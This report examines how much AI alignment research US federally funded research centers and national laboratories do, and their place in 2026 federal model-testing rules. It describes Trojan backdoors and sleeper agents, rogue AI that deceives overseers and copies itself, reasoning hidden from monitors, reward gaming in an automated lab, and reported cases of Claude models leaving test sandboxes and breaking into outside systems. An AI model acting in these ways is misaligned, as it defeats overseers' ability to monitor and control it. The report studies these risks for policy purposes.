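RAND's FFRDCs may well do classified work on AI. But RAND's published work is weak evidence of what an FFRDC would do, because researchers at its donor-supported centers could start projects on their own initiative, while an FFRDC needs its sponsor's approval.

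### Why study centers rarely train or take apart models

A study and analysis center exists to advise officials, and its sponsors usually ask about strategy, budgets or policy. A typical project might assess which AI systems the Air Force should buy. This work requires people who can interview experts, run exercises and compare costs, and it gives the center little reason to keep a team that trains models.

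Training a frontier model would also be too expensive. RAND's report on model weights cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A training run like Gemini Ultra's would have cost about 85% of what RAND's four FFRDCs together spent on research in fiscal year 2025.

The main obstacles to a center studying the internal workings of models are probably its mission, its shortage of suitable specialists, the cap on staff time at the Pentagon's centers, and the fact that developers keep the weights of their best closed models. Cost is a weaker reason, because a small team can study an open model on rented computers, and RAND's biology researchers already had the engineers to run agents on seven models.

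MITRE's engineering centers are closer to the technology, but they may not compete with companies or, according to MITRE (2025), manufacture products. They could train a small model for an experiment, but not develop a commercial rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

The three research and development laboratories that the Department of Defense sponsors are better suited to hands-on work. They are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing. The last works for the National Security Agency and is separate from the institute's study center, which advises the Pentagon on policy.

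A study center can contribute to alignment by defining what counts as a dangerous failure, designing tests and planning for emergencies. It can also test a model's behavior through ordinary user access, much as RAND did in its biology experiment. But if a model deceived its testers, the center would need help from the developer or a technical laboratory to find the cause inside the model and try to remove it.

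## How much alignment research do the centers do now?

Public evidence suggests that the centers do little alignment research. The national laboratories do a lot of work on whether AI systems give correct answers and whether attackers can fool them, and some of this work is close to alignment research. But none of their best-known public programs is mainly about whether a model hides its aims, games its training or gives an honest account of its reasoning.

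Counting alignment papers would be the most direct measure, but it would be hard because the Energy Department's publications office files most AI papers under mathematics and computing, whatever their subject, and "trustworthy" in a title can mean accurate, secure or honest. Research awards are easier to survey, and the Genesis Mission's first-year awards are the nearest thing to a systematic sample. Individual papers and programs show what the work involves.

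### Reliable, robust and aligned

A reliable model answers ordinary questions correctly, and a robust one keeps doing so when the input is unusual or someone has altered it to cause a mistake. Many laboratory scientists also work on uncertainty, which means getting a model to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 should be correct.

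Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a fuel tank will survive a fire. If the model makes an arithmetic mistake, it is unreliable. If a saboteur changes a few numbers in the input and the model misses an obvious danger, it is not robust. If the simulation crashes and the model reports success anyway because its training rewarded finished tasks, it has an alignment problem.

The centers' research on uncertainty comes closest to alignment, because a model that reports when it is uncertain is honest in a limited way. But a well-calibrated model could still pursue the wrong goal, and a deceptive one could deliberately misreport its confidence.

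### Livermore's work on robustness

Lawrence Livermore has an active group in this area. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied programs that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The best programs sort almost all the photographs correctly, but an attacker can cause many errors by making changes to the pixels that are too small for most people to notice. Under a standard set of attacks, the best earlier programs were right only about 70% of the time.

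The Livermore team measured how accuracy under attack changed with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificial training images. They used the results to plan a more efficient training run, which reached 74% accuracy under attack. Their formulas also predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power.

They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacks had changed the picture so much that it no longer showed the original object. The "human alignment" in the title refers to this comparison with human eyesight and has little to do with a model's goals. But alignment researchers could use the same approach to ask whether a bad behavior, such as inventing results, would disappear with more training or level off at a rate above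 zero.

A second project came closer to alignment. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong, Duan and colleagues at several universities and Livermore, tested how shrinking a language model to run on cheaper hardware affects its behavior. They applied five compression methods to three models and measured eight qualities, including fairness, privacy, ethical judgment and resistance to attack. Storing each weight in four bits did little harm, but deleting half of the weights made the models noticeably less trustworthy. A laboratory that compressed a model for a classified network would have a practical reason to repeat these tests.

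The laboratories also help to build models that could be harder to oversee. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehavior. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, including two Livermore scientists, described a model that reasons longer by repeating a block of internal calculations, without putting the intermediate steps into words. They trained the model, which has 3.5 billion weights, on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer.

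The extra repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically. But they produce no written reasoning for a monitor to read. Someone would have to interpret the internal calculations directly, which is a difficult kind of alignment research. Outside researchers can attempt it because the model is small and its developers released it openly.

### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

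Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023, with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security among its early partners. The center studies weaknesses in AI systems that the government uses or might use. It first focused on cybersecurity, biometrics such as face recognition, map and satellite image analysis, and nuclear nonproliferation.

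A typical question for such a center is whether someone could get past a face-recognition gate by wearing specially patterned glasses. This is security testing, but the center's skills would transfer fairly well to alignment, because people who look for inputs that make a model fail could also look for situations in which it misbehaves without an attacker. The center would need a sponsor who wanted that research.

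### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

The government's most sustained public research on hidden behavior in AI models was TrojAI, a program that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) launched in 2019. IARPA pays for risky research that might help the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI dealt with Trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, it might recognize ordinary stop signs but read one with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

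Outside teams, including groups at SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute, developed ways to detect Trojans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote software to create Trojaned models for practice. NIST is a government agency and the Applied Physics Laboratory is no longer an FFRDC, so the program is only indirect evidence of what FFRDCs do.

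The first round worked as follows:

1. NIST released 1,000 models that classified pictures of invented traffic signs. Half contained a Trojan, and NIST labeled which ones.
2. Each team used these models to develop a detector, a program that examines a model and estimates the probability that it contains a Trojan.
3. The team sent its detector to NIST, which ran it on other models that the team had never seen.
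4. NIST scored the estimates and put the results on a public leaderboard.

The main score penalized confident mistakes. If a detector gave probability *p* to the correct answer, its penalty for that model was −ln *p*. A detector that always answered 50% would have an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. The program's target was half that, about 0.35. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of about 71% would meet it.

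Later rounds covered other kinds of AI, including language models. The program's final report, published in 2026, describes two main approaches to detection. One looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights. The other, trigger inversion, works backward from a suspicious output to find an input that would cause it. The report presents detection as partly solved and leaves some problems for later researchers.

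It also discusses "natural" Trojans, which are odd patterns that a model trained on clean data can learn to respond to wrongly, even though nobody planted them. These matter for alignment because they show that hidden behavior can arise without an attacker. A detector that finds only deliberate tampering would miss such behavior, while one that flags every natural quirk would raise false alarms about models nobody had tampered with.

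TrojAI addresses a problem similar to one that alignment researchers worry about, in which a model behaves well in tests but badly when some condition changes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behavior persisted after standard safety training.

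But TrojAI's testers had an advantage that alignment researchers usually lack, because they had planted the Trojans themselves and knew which answers were correct. If a frontier model developed a hidden aim, nobody would have correct answers to check against, and the trigger might be an idea such as "nobody is checking this" instead of a yellow sticker. A cleared center could make progress on this problem by planting such aims in open models and having a separate team look for them.

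### A Los Alamos paper on rogue AI

At least a few laboratory staff take seriously the possibility that an AI system could escape control. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that AI is undermining assumptions behind US defense plans. Generous works in Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, whose deputy director told Vox that he could not recall talking with colleagues about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

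The paper describes a powerful rogue AI as a new kind of enemy. It cites other researchers' evidence that large models can deceive their overseers and hide their true objectives, and that they show some potential to copy themselves. A rogue AI would have different motives from the hostile governments and groups of people that defense planners usually think about, and it might be impossible to deter or threaten.

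Generous and colleagues make a policy argument and cite experiments done by others. They first propose a large effort to find out what threats AI could help an enemy create. Until recently, they reason, American scientists could judge what a rival might invent by looking at their own progress. But AI may find routes that no person would think of, and no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer could discover, so the only way to find out is to try it.

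By one estimate, agents could generate and test a thousand new code-breaking ideas for a few hundred dollars, while a small team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one idea that is unlikely to work. Running agents therefore makes sense where solutions are easy to check, even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success.

That proposal would create a need for alignment research inside the laboratories. Staff could not review everything that 100,000 agents did while searching for new weapons or ways around defenses, so they would need automatic monitors and some reason to believe that the agents weren't misleading the monitors. A quick check of the final answer would show whether a code-breaking method works, but not what else the agents did while looking for it.

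### What the Genesis Mission paid for

The Genesis Mission made 278 awards in July 2026. National laboratories led 87 of them, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 18 more in October and gave a first-year total of 297, although the two rounds add up to 296.

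Most of the awards are small. A Phase I project gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to try out a way of using AI in research. Phase II projects last three years, and the 12 that the department announced in October total $159 million, or about $13 million each.

Many of the projects' subjects are public. The groups in the table overlap because a laboratory can lead a biology project, so together they cover at most 106 different awards, about a third of the total.

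| Group of awards | Number | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| July awards from the biological and environmental research program | 58 | Biology and the environment |
| Led by Pacific Northwest | 16 | The power grid, nuclear plants, geothermal energy, automated research |
| Led by Los Alamos or Sandia | 13 | Fusion, nuclear fuel, critical minerals |
| Phase II awards announced in October | 12 | Fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes, microchips, accelerators, quantum computing |
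| Phase I awards led by Brookhaven | 7 | Microelectronics, nuclear and particle physics, computing, the atmosphere |

The figures come from the DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), PNNL (2026), Horwath, the Department of Energy and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026).

Individual titles also suggest that the projects use AI as a tool for research. Six neighboring entries in the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) cover X-ray imaging of materials, plasma physics, quantum error correction, metal fatigue in fusion reactors, a quantum sensor run by AI agents, and Agent Bayes, a model for scientific reasoning. Only the Agent Bayes title is mainly about AI, and that model will help scientists design experiments and compare theories, according to Sandia Lab News (2026).

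At least two of the 297 projects are about whether AI itself can be trusted. One, at the University of Arizona, will make scientific work that relies on AI harder to attack, according to the Arizona Technology Council. The other, at the University of Texas at Arlington, is closer to alignment research.

### A "trust layer" for particle accelerators

Habeeb Olufowobi leads the Texas project, with collaborators at three other universities and Los Alamos. The Department of Energy is paying $750,000 for it, according to Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest*. The project concerns EPICS, free software that controls particle accelerators and other large scientific machines. Laboratories increasingly use AI models to interpret data from these machines and recommend what to do next.

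The team will build a "trust layer" that monitors the models and blocks suspicious outputs before they affect the machine. It will show human operators why an output is rated risky and follow set policies for responding safely (UTA, 2026).

If an AI model recommended a magnet setting that would steer a particle beam into the wall of an accelerator, a trust layer could compare the recommendation with recent readings, give it a high risk score and hold it until an operator had checked it. This would work whether a hacker had tampered with the model or the model had made a mistake.

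The same layer could contain some kinds of misalignment, because it doesn't depend on the model being aligned. It would be less effective against a model that chose settings just inside the safe range to get a better score, because each recommendation would look normal on its own. To catch that, the team would have to study what goal the model's recommendations served over many steps, and the public descriptions don't suggest that they plan to.

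The award is about 0.25% of the $293.76 million the department expected to spend on the first year's projects. The largest award in July, for nuclear energy, is 80 times as large.

### What the call for proposals asked for

The Genesis awards contain little alignment research partly because the Department of Energy didn't ask for any by name. *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the department's slides for applicants, lists the 21 topics they had to choose from, which are divided into 99 focus areas. Seventeen topics are scientific and technical challenges, such as fusion and water supply. The other four are general needs of the Genesis computing platform, and three of those include work on making AI trustworthy.

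The table lists the five focus areas in these three topics that are closest to alignment, as the Department of Energy's call for applications describes them.

| Focus area | What the department wanted | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI for scientific software | Guarantees of numerical correctness, repeatable results, estimates of uncertainty | The AI writes faulty code |
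| Trustworthy mathematical and symbolic reasoning | Models that are provably better at complex mathematics | The AI makes a mistake in a derivation |
| Adversarial robustness and resilience | AI tools that search scientific models for weaknesses and strengthen them | An attacker fools the model |
| Data provenance and integrity | Tools that detect tampering in large datasets | An attacker corrupts the training data |
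| Real-time attack detection | Systems that watch a model for attacks while it trains or runs | An attacker changes the model's conclusions |

If the 297 awards were spread evenly over the 99 focus areas, about 15 would fall in these five. The real number could be quite different, since some areas must have attracted more good proposals than others. Even if there were 15 projects, they would deal mainly with mistakes and attackers.

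Another kind of failure falls between those two. Suppose an AI agent runs an automated battery laboratory and is told to maximize measured capacity. It discovers that charging the cells in an unusual order makes the sensor read too high, then charges every cell that way. The agent is gaming its reward, a standard problem in alignment research, even though its code is correct and nobody has attacked it.

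The department's call describes the AI systems it wants, which would form hypotheses, design experiments, analyze the results and refine their understanding without constant human direction. Such agents could get into this situation. An applicant could probably have proposed a study of reward gaming under the heading of trustworthy software, or as part of a project on automated laboratories. But Phase I projects have to assess whether AI gives their research an advantage, with a decision after six months on whether they may go on to Phase II. A study showing that an agent had cheated would be valuable, but would not obviously earn the team a larger grant to develop it.

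The rules also barred FFRDCs outside the Department of Energy from leading a team that proposed such a study, though they could join one. MITRE, RAND and MIT Lincoln Laboratory would each have needed a university, company or national laboratory to lead.

### What the laboratory directors talk about

In June 2026 OpenAI published a conversation between Thom Mason, director of Los Alamos, and Kim Budil, director of Livermore. They mainly discussed the "AI overhang", the gap between what frontier AI can already do and what institutions use it for. OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026) has a full transcript, although some remarks are attributed to the wrong speaker.

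Speed of adoption was the biggest worry. Budil said Livermore was changing very fast but that it was "still too slow". Staff buy intelligent machines for classified areas and then have to remove the parts that communicate. Researchers have taken up AI eagerly, while people who work directly on weapons are more cautious because mistakes could be serious. The directors wanted more computing power, easier partnerships with AI companies and more freedom for technical staff to decide how to spend money.

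They also discussed misuse. The laboratories study how people could do harm with AI, and one speaker said that the barriers to entry in biology were already close to zero. Both directors were concerned that a rival country might use AI to make a breakthrough without warning. The proposed answer was to push ahead with AI at home, as the best way to learn what others could do with it. As an example, Los Alamos showed URSA, a system of AI agents, improving the design of an explosive charge. URSA reads the literature, proposes designs, tests them in fast simulations and tries again.

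The conversation came closest to alignment when one speaker discussed validation, the practice of checking a computer's results against real experiments. The speaker pointed out that the laboratories have never simply believed their simulations, and that checking matters even more with AI because people have "very poor understanding of how it actually arrives at its conclusions". An alignment researcher might try to improve that understanding, whereas the laboratories habitually treat the model as a black box and test its output.

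That habit has served them well, and it suits a system like URSA because people can test its explosive designs. It works less well for an agent that writes software, manages files or summarizes intelligence reports, because there may be no experiment that would reveal a bad result. It also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of AI models because, unlike explosives, they can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

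Neither director raised the possibility that a model might deceive its users or resist their control. One mentioned AI that improves itself, but only as a comparison with economic competition between countries. This is modest evidence about priorities, because the conversation lasted about 40 minutes, an AI company hosted it, and the moderators had chosen the overhang as the theme. Directors also speak mostly about what they need from Washington, and may leave research on model behavior to others.

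The Energy Department's leaders measure success in similar terms. According to AIP, Under Secretary Darío Gil told Congress that the Genesis Mission's progress would show in its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models and the number of scientists using them. A laboratory could do well on all of these measures with a model that sometimes misleads its users, at least until the scientists noticed and stopped using it.

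### The British alternative

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government body can do security testing and also pay for open alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services provided free computing time. Other backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Anthropic and several charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, from eight countries.

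The British fund is roughly $36 million, all of it for alignment, compared with $294 million for the first year of Genesis awards. Many of the British grants are about the size of a Phase I award. The Department of Energy could match the British fund by setting aside about an eighth of one year's Genesis money. It already has the means to review hundreds of proposals and the computers to support the winners.

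The comparison has limits. Genesis exists to speed up science, so one wouldn't expect it to spend most of its money on alignment. Other US agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, have also funded AI safety research. The British institute mainly funds people outside government, so its grants don't show that a laboratory with a weapons mission would do alignment research well itself.

The US laboratories could publish a research agenda like the institute's, which divides alignment into specific questions, including how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers. A mathematician or economist with no background in AI safety can read that agenda and propose a project. The Genesis call does the same for 99 other problems, and physicists and biologists answered it in record numbers.

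### What could be happening in secret

None of this rules out alignment research in classified programs. The Department of Energy told Genesis applicants that the National Nuclear Security Administration would handle the security-focused challenges through a separate process, so the public awards don't cover the part of the mission closest to weapons. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, and any serious misbehavior staff found in the model there would probably be classified too. An intelligence agency that relied on a model would have good reason to test it for hidden aims and keep the results secret.

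Secrecy can explain the absence of some kinds of work better than others. A study of a secret model might never appear publicly, but staff could usually publish methods they had tested on open models. Livermore publishes its robustness research even though the same methods could protect weapons systems. A laboratory with a large alignment team would probably publish some papers, recruit specialists openly and send people to the field's conferences.

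A small team could easily go unnoticed. Five or ten cleared people examining a model before a weapons program used it would need no new grant or public job advertisements. They could pay for the work from laboratory-directed research money or a larger project's budget. The laboratories publish the titles and summaries of many projects they fund this way, but they omit the classified ones or describe them only vaguely.

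## What role do the 2026 federal testing rules give them?

The main 2026 federal rules on testing frontier models don't name any national laboratory or other FFRDC. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models' cyber abilities qualify them for government review. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, has proposed adding four FFRDCs as outside assessors. A Senate bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy that covers alignment as well as dangerous abilities. Neither proposal has become policy.

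### The cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to create a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary review process, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The departments were Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the White House's national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For a developer that takes part, the process works roughly like this:

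1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests. The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
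3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to any "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, could search its own software for holes before criminals had the same tool.
5. The developer releases the model when it chooses. The order does not authorize any requirement for a license or permit.

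Developers may still hesitate to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for lawmakers, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

The order does not mention the Department of Energy. It tells the three departments to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so those departments could ask the laboratories for help. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing, an FFRDC that works for the NSA, may already be doing some of this work, but there is no public confirmation that it is involved in the benchmark.

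The Energy Department has a clearer role under NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, because its partnerships with AI companies could include joint testing. The laboratories could take part in that testing, although this part of the memorandum is mainly about protecting data centers and advanced AI from outside threats.

### How the review has worked since June

The White House finished the framework for the voluntary review by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then discussed it with companies in private. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that researchers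 and allied governments outside the process have had to guess at the rules.

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The weapons laboratories already have secure facilities that might suit this work. Various administration officials would conduct the review instead of a single agency, so the Energy Department could be involved.

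The exclusion of open models matters less for research, because laboratory staff can download and study those models. Timing is a bigger limitation, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing that late gives the most accurate picture of what customers will get, but if testers found that a model deceived its users, the developer would have little time to find the cause and retrain the model before the planned release.

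The government was approving trusted partners before it finished the framework. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an index of withheld records that lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17. The messages identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. A laboratory that subscribed to a company's models could have been on such a list, but the names are secret.

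### CAISI's role

The order does not name CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, but it does require consultation with NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Days after the order, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

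CAISI still helps develop tests. By late October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the company Scale AI had released the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

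DualChem is security testing, because it measures how much a model could help a novice and where safeguards are weak. In its tests, models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This result is also relevant to alignment, because a developer that had trained its model to weigh risk against benefit would want to know why refusals did not increase.

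The laboratories can contribute to CAISI's work through the TRAINS task force, but the task force's future is uncertain because President Trump has rescinded the memorandum behind it.

### Four FFRDCs as outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed a more formal role for FFRDCs. Liu objects that under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If a model passed one of the hacking tests by reading an answer accidentally left in a file, the NSA might overestimate the model's abilities, and an assessor who repeated the test could find the error.

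The Department of Defense would designate qualified FFRDCs as assessors of the evaluation standards. Liu names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The Department of Defense sponsors all four, and none is a national laboratory. They have experience with AI and cybersecurity, and already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service's security before a federal agency authorizes its use.

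Liu considers the centers disinterested because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is covered. Businesses pay for less than 1% of research at FFRDCs overall, which supports this view. But a center could still have a conflict of interest. If the Institute for Defense Analyses had helped the NSA build the benchmark, for example, it would be assessing its own work.

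The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but calls this manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That view is probably too optimistic. Requests for the centers' staff time already exceed the congressional cap, so the new work would displace other projects.

The cost also depends on what the centers would assess. The main recommendation refers to evaluation standards, which a center could review once and update occasionally. Elsewhere, Liu says the centers would assess developers' models, which would mean new work with every release. The centers would have to do that work within the 30-day access period or start before it.

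### Competition with private auditors

Liu's plan can comply with the rule against FFRDCs competing with private firms if the Department of Defense assigns the work under its existing agreements with the centers. If the department asked for bids instead, the four centers couldn't submit any.

The department would still need to explain why an ordinary contractor couldn't do the work as effectively, and that may become harder as private firms gain experience with frontier models. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They made four commitments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

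1. Internal controls will monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team will check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. A committee of the company's board will oversee this work and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations, though Trump called it morally binding.

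An accord auditor would examine a company's controls, while Liu's assessors would examine the government's tests, so having both would duplicate little work. The Department of Defense could reasonably prefer an FFRDC as the assessor, because the assessor would see a classified benchmark and perhaps several rival companies' unreleased models, and a firm that earned fees from one of those companies would have a conflict of interest.

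An FFRDC might also be able to serve as a company's auditor under the accord, since the competition rule applies to federal contracts and the company's contract with its auditor wouldn't be one. The sponsor would have to allow the work, though, and a center paid by a developer could no longer claim the independence that makes it attractive to Liu.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would give the Department of Energy a much larger role. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the department to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of becoming law. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request,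 provide code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its system, even as an open model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The program would offer classified tests of how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include use of the AI as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure and serious damage to civil liberties or labor markets. They also include two that bear directly on alignment:

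- **Loss of control** includes cases in which a system breaks rules that its designers or operators set, pursues goals they did not intend, or undermines their oversight or ability to shut it down.
- **Scheming** means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's true abilities and objectives.

The definition of loss of control includes any behavior contrary to instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would technically qualify. The department would have to decide which failures were serious enough to test for. Still, an evaluator following the bill would look for deception, which the order's cyber benchmark does not require, as well as dangerous abilities.

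If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop proposals for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not authorize the government to take over a company. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

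The bill doesn't mention the national laboratories, but the department would probably use them, since they have most of its technical staff and computers. The bill calls for independent third-party assessments where feasible. A national laboratory might not seem independent enough, because the department sponsors it and would be running the program. One of the Defense Department's FFRDCs or a cleared university team would be a better choice.

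A year after its introduction, the bill had not reached a vote. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent attacks by groups of AI agents had made legislation more urgent (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the November elections, and Trump had called warnings about AI destroying humanity a hoax. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

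Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan preferred to give responsibility for AI safety to the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work. Her bill with Representative Jay Obernolte would require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

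### Alignment or dangerous abilities?

| Rule or proposal | Status | Stated role for the centers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for developers | None | Cyber abilities |
| CAISI's DualChem benchmark | Released in October 2026 | None | Dangerous chemistry knowledge and safeguards |
| Federation of American Scientists proposal | Not adopted | Outside assessors | Cyber abilities, since it keeps the order's benchmark |
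| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None | Alignment and dangerous abilities |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Not passed | None, though the Energy Department would run the program | Alignment and dangerous abilities |

The "national security risks" in the leaked framework could include more than cyber abilities, but the term has no public definition. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security.

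A cyber test can reveal an alignment problem by accident. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A benchmark might count such a break-in as skill, but an alignment researcher would want to know why the model left the test environment and whether it understood that it lacked permission. FFRDC staff who worked on the classified benchmark could investigate both questions if the NSA asked them to.

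### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records about the framework in August 2026 and sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on September 1. It called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The suit seeks the review's rules, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved, but not any model's test results.

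Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The claim about companies goes further than the order, which gives the government no power to block a release. The claim about customers is more accurate, since officials help choose the trusted partners.

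Hickok made a broader case against secrecy. The government publishes the criteria for approving drugs and testing vehicle safety, and courts and independent experts can examine the records later. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Some of a model's developers may not learn how it scored because they lack clearances.

The government responded to the request in mid-September with 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found largely uninformative. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, it gave these reasons:

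| Record | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged advice |
| The 28 messages about trusted partners | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | Privileged advice |

The government said that releasing the records could reasonably be expected to do "grave damage to national security". That seems inconsistent with a White House official's statement to Axios in August that the administration would not necessarily share material widely even if it was unclassified. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the framework may contain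 some classified details.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. Publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Hickok acknowledges. It would also let developers train models on the questions, making the scores less meaningful. Scale keeps DualChem's data private for that reason, but still reports how models perform. The government could also keep its test questions private while disclosing its legal authority and the kinds of risk it reviews.

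Assessors from FFRDCs could check the secret tests without publishing them, which would answer part of the objection, but the public would still have to trust their conclusions. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has a similar weakness, because it requires reports to developers and Congress but not to the public. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the framework.

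## How independent are they of their sponsors and of AI companies?

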